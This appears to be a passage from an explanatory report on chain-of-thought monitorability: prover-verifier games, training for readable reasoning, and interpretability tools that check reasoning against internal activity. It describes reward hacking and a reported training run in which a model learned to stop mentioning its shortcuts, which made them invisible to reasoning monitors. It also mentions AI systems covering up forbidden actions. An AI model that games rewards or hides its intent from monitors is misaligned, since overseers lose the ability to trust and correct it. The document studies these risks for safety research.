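Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in whatever way works best while another turned its work into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small open models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy, then stopped training it. A separate translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier would find them convincing. A sneaky translator tried to make wrong answers convincing, and was given the right answer so that it could avoid it.

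| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator therefore lowered accuracy by only about one problem in the whole test. The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the translator's advantage, because Kim and Lee didn't let that game's prover reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor result. They put the loss of accuracy in the original OpenAI experiment at 20 percentage points, with 60 percent accuracy instead of 80.

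Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, and theirs did so 99.8 percent of the time. This is much weaker than faithfulness as defined here, because a translator could replace the solver's working with an entirely different argument and still count as faithful if the answer matched. Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions were generally shorter and more structured than the originals, but they didn't test them on people.

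This doesn't always matter. Someone who wants to know whether a proof is right can check it without knowing how it was produced. But the lawyer at the probate firm can't easily check the deadlines herself, so she needs to know whether the agent copied them. She would want to see the untranslated working too, even if she needed help reading it.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how a verifier can learn to judge reasoning one step at a time. Its mathematical guarantees hold even if the model producing the steps changes during training or produces steps designed to mislead the verifier. Such a verifier could reject the step that makes Shawna 15 without waiting for the final answer. But it would check only whether the written steps are sound, which doesn't show that they produced the answer.

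### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that because current models reason in ordinary language, developers can check that reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They warn that developers could lose this opportunity by changing how they reward models, or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

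A model that is punished for writing that it plans to cheat can avoid the punishment either by not cheating or by not writing about it. If the evaluator can't reliably detect the cheating itself, training may well favour the second. Kirchner and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method. They thought it might be better to train a separate translator than to train the chain of thought directly, partly because pressure on the reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intent.

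This seems to have happened in a case Google reported. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released.

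During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating far less.

If we treat the 26 percent as a rise in the number of shortcuts, and start from 100 of them, the figures work out roughly as follows:

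| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By this estimate, the shortcuts that the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61 percent, probably because the model used fewer or milder words even for shortcuts it still disclosed, much as people on TikTok write "unalive" when they discuss death. A reader who relied on the 61 percent figure would therefore misjudge both how often the model took shortcuts and how often it disclosed them.

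The rising share of silent shortcuts would not be enough on its own either. That share would also rise if the model gave up most of the shortcuts it used to announce and took no more silent ones than before. We need the evidence from the solutions to rule this out.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, presumably from whatever graded the model's work, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26 percent rise, because the quoted passage doesn't give the corresponding figure for the other run, and models often learn more shortcuts as training continues. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

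Models may also differ in how easily they can adjust their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### The case for training it to be readable

Training a model for correct answers also changes the text that leads to those answers, even when the model isn't rewarded or penalized for how that text reads. Kirchner and colleagues trained their comparison model this way, and its solutions became unintelligible.

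Models may also stop needing to write their reasoning down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier work showing that a model has to reason in writing when a task is too hard to do entirely internally. But as models improve, fewer tasks are that hard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, written reasoning could gradually stop containing anything useful, even if developers never interfere with it.

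*Monitorability Is Trainable* trains models to produce reasoning that is more useful to monitors. This worked in several settings, whether or not the models' monitorability had already deteriorated. The training was also linked to gains in faithfulness, which matters because a model could in principle learn to produce reasoning that satisfies the monitor but has nothing to do with its answers.

This result can be reconciled with Google's because the two kinds of training reward different things. Under a penalty for mentioning shortcuts, the agent that copied the test's expected dates does better if it leaves the copying out of its reasoning. If it were instead rewarded whenever a monitor correctly predicted its behaviour from its reasoning, leaving the copying out would lower its reward, because the monitor would wrongly predict an honest repair. So the case against penalising a model for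 what its reasoning reveals is much stronger than the case against all training on reasoning.

Rewarding disclosure has risks of its own. Checking whether the monitor was right requires knowing what the agent did, and the shortcuts that matter most are the ones nobody has found. Like other evaluators, the monitor also has blind spots, and a model might learn to disclose only the kinds of misbehaviour that the training covers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* says it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion.

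A developer can reduce these risks by training only the explanation that users see, as Kim and Lee did, and not the reasoning. Using a separate model for the explanation helps, since training one model to write better explanations could also change how it writes its reasoning. A developer that does train the reasoning should check the solutions for shortcuts as well as the reasoning, because Google's run would have looked like a success from the reasoning alone.

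### Checking the reasoning against internal activity

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. In principle, they can check the model's written reasoning against its internal activity, which isn't written for a reader. If the written reasoning describes calculating a deadline, but the internal activity shows the model recalling a date from the test file, the reasoning is unfaithful.

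One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, between the prompt and the answer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average to translate the model's internal activity into words. If a model wrote only "45" in answer to the question about Shawna's father, the lens might show "nine" partway through, which would suggest that the model had worked out Shawna's age first.

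Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts internal activity into clusters, fits a separate table to each, learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

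In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. A full explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving practical. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that investigations of real incidents, including attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions, often depend on what the model was "thinking".

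Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations on models in use, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. To see how demanding that role would be, suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of hidden shortcuts and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 contains a hidden shortcut, then 100,000 runs would produce 90 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. The flags would still help investigators decide where to look, but a company couldn't block every flagged run without stopping a lot of honest work.

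Translations of a model's internal activity into text can also be readable without being faithful, and nobody can look up what the model was actually "thinking" to check them. Researchers can partly test a translation tool by training a model to have a secret habit, such as copying dates from test files, and seeing whether the translation reveals it. Success would show that the tool can find a planted habit, but a habit that arose by accident in ordinary training might look quite different inside the model.
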